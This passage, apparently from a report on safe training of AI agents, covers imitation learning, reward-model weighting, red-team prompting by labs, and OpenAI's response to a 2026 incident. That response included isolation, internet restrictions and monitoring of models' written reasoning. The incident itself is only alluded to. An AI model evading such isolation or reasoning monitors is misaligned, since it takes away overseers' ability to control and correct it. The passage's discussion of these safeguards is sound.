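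Another option is to explore less. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers often train deployed agents mainly to imitate good examples, because this is cheaper and avoids unsafe exploration. Abbeel and Ng trained their helicopter from demonstrations for much the same reason.

There is little evidence on whether the leading laboratories use explicit cost limits. In 2023, Dai and colleagues wrote that existing methods with several reward models, such as Meta's for Llama 2, needed people to set the weights by hand. They also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. After the 2026 incident, OpenAI announced stronger isolation, tighter internet restrictions, stricter alignment requirements and more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out. None of these measures is a limit on expected cost, but a company can describe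 an incident without publishing its training objective. These documents therefore don't show whether any leading laboratory trains its models with such a limit.
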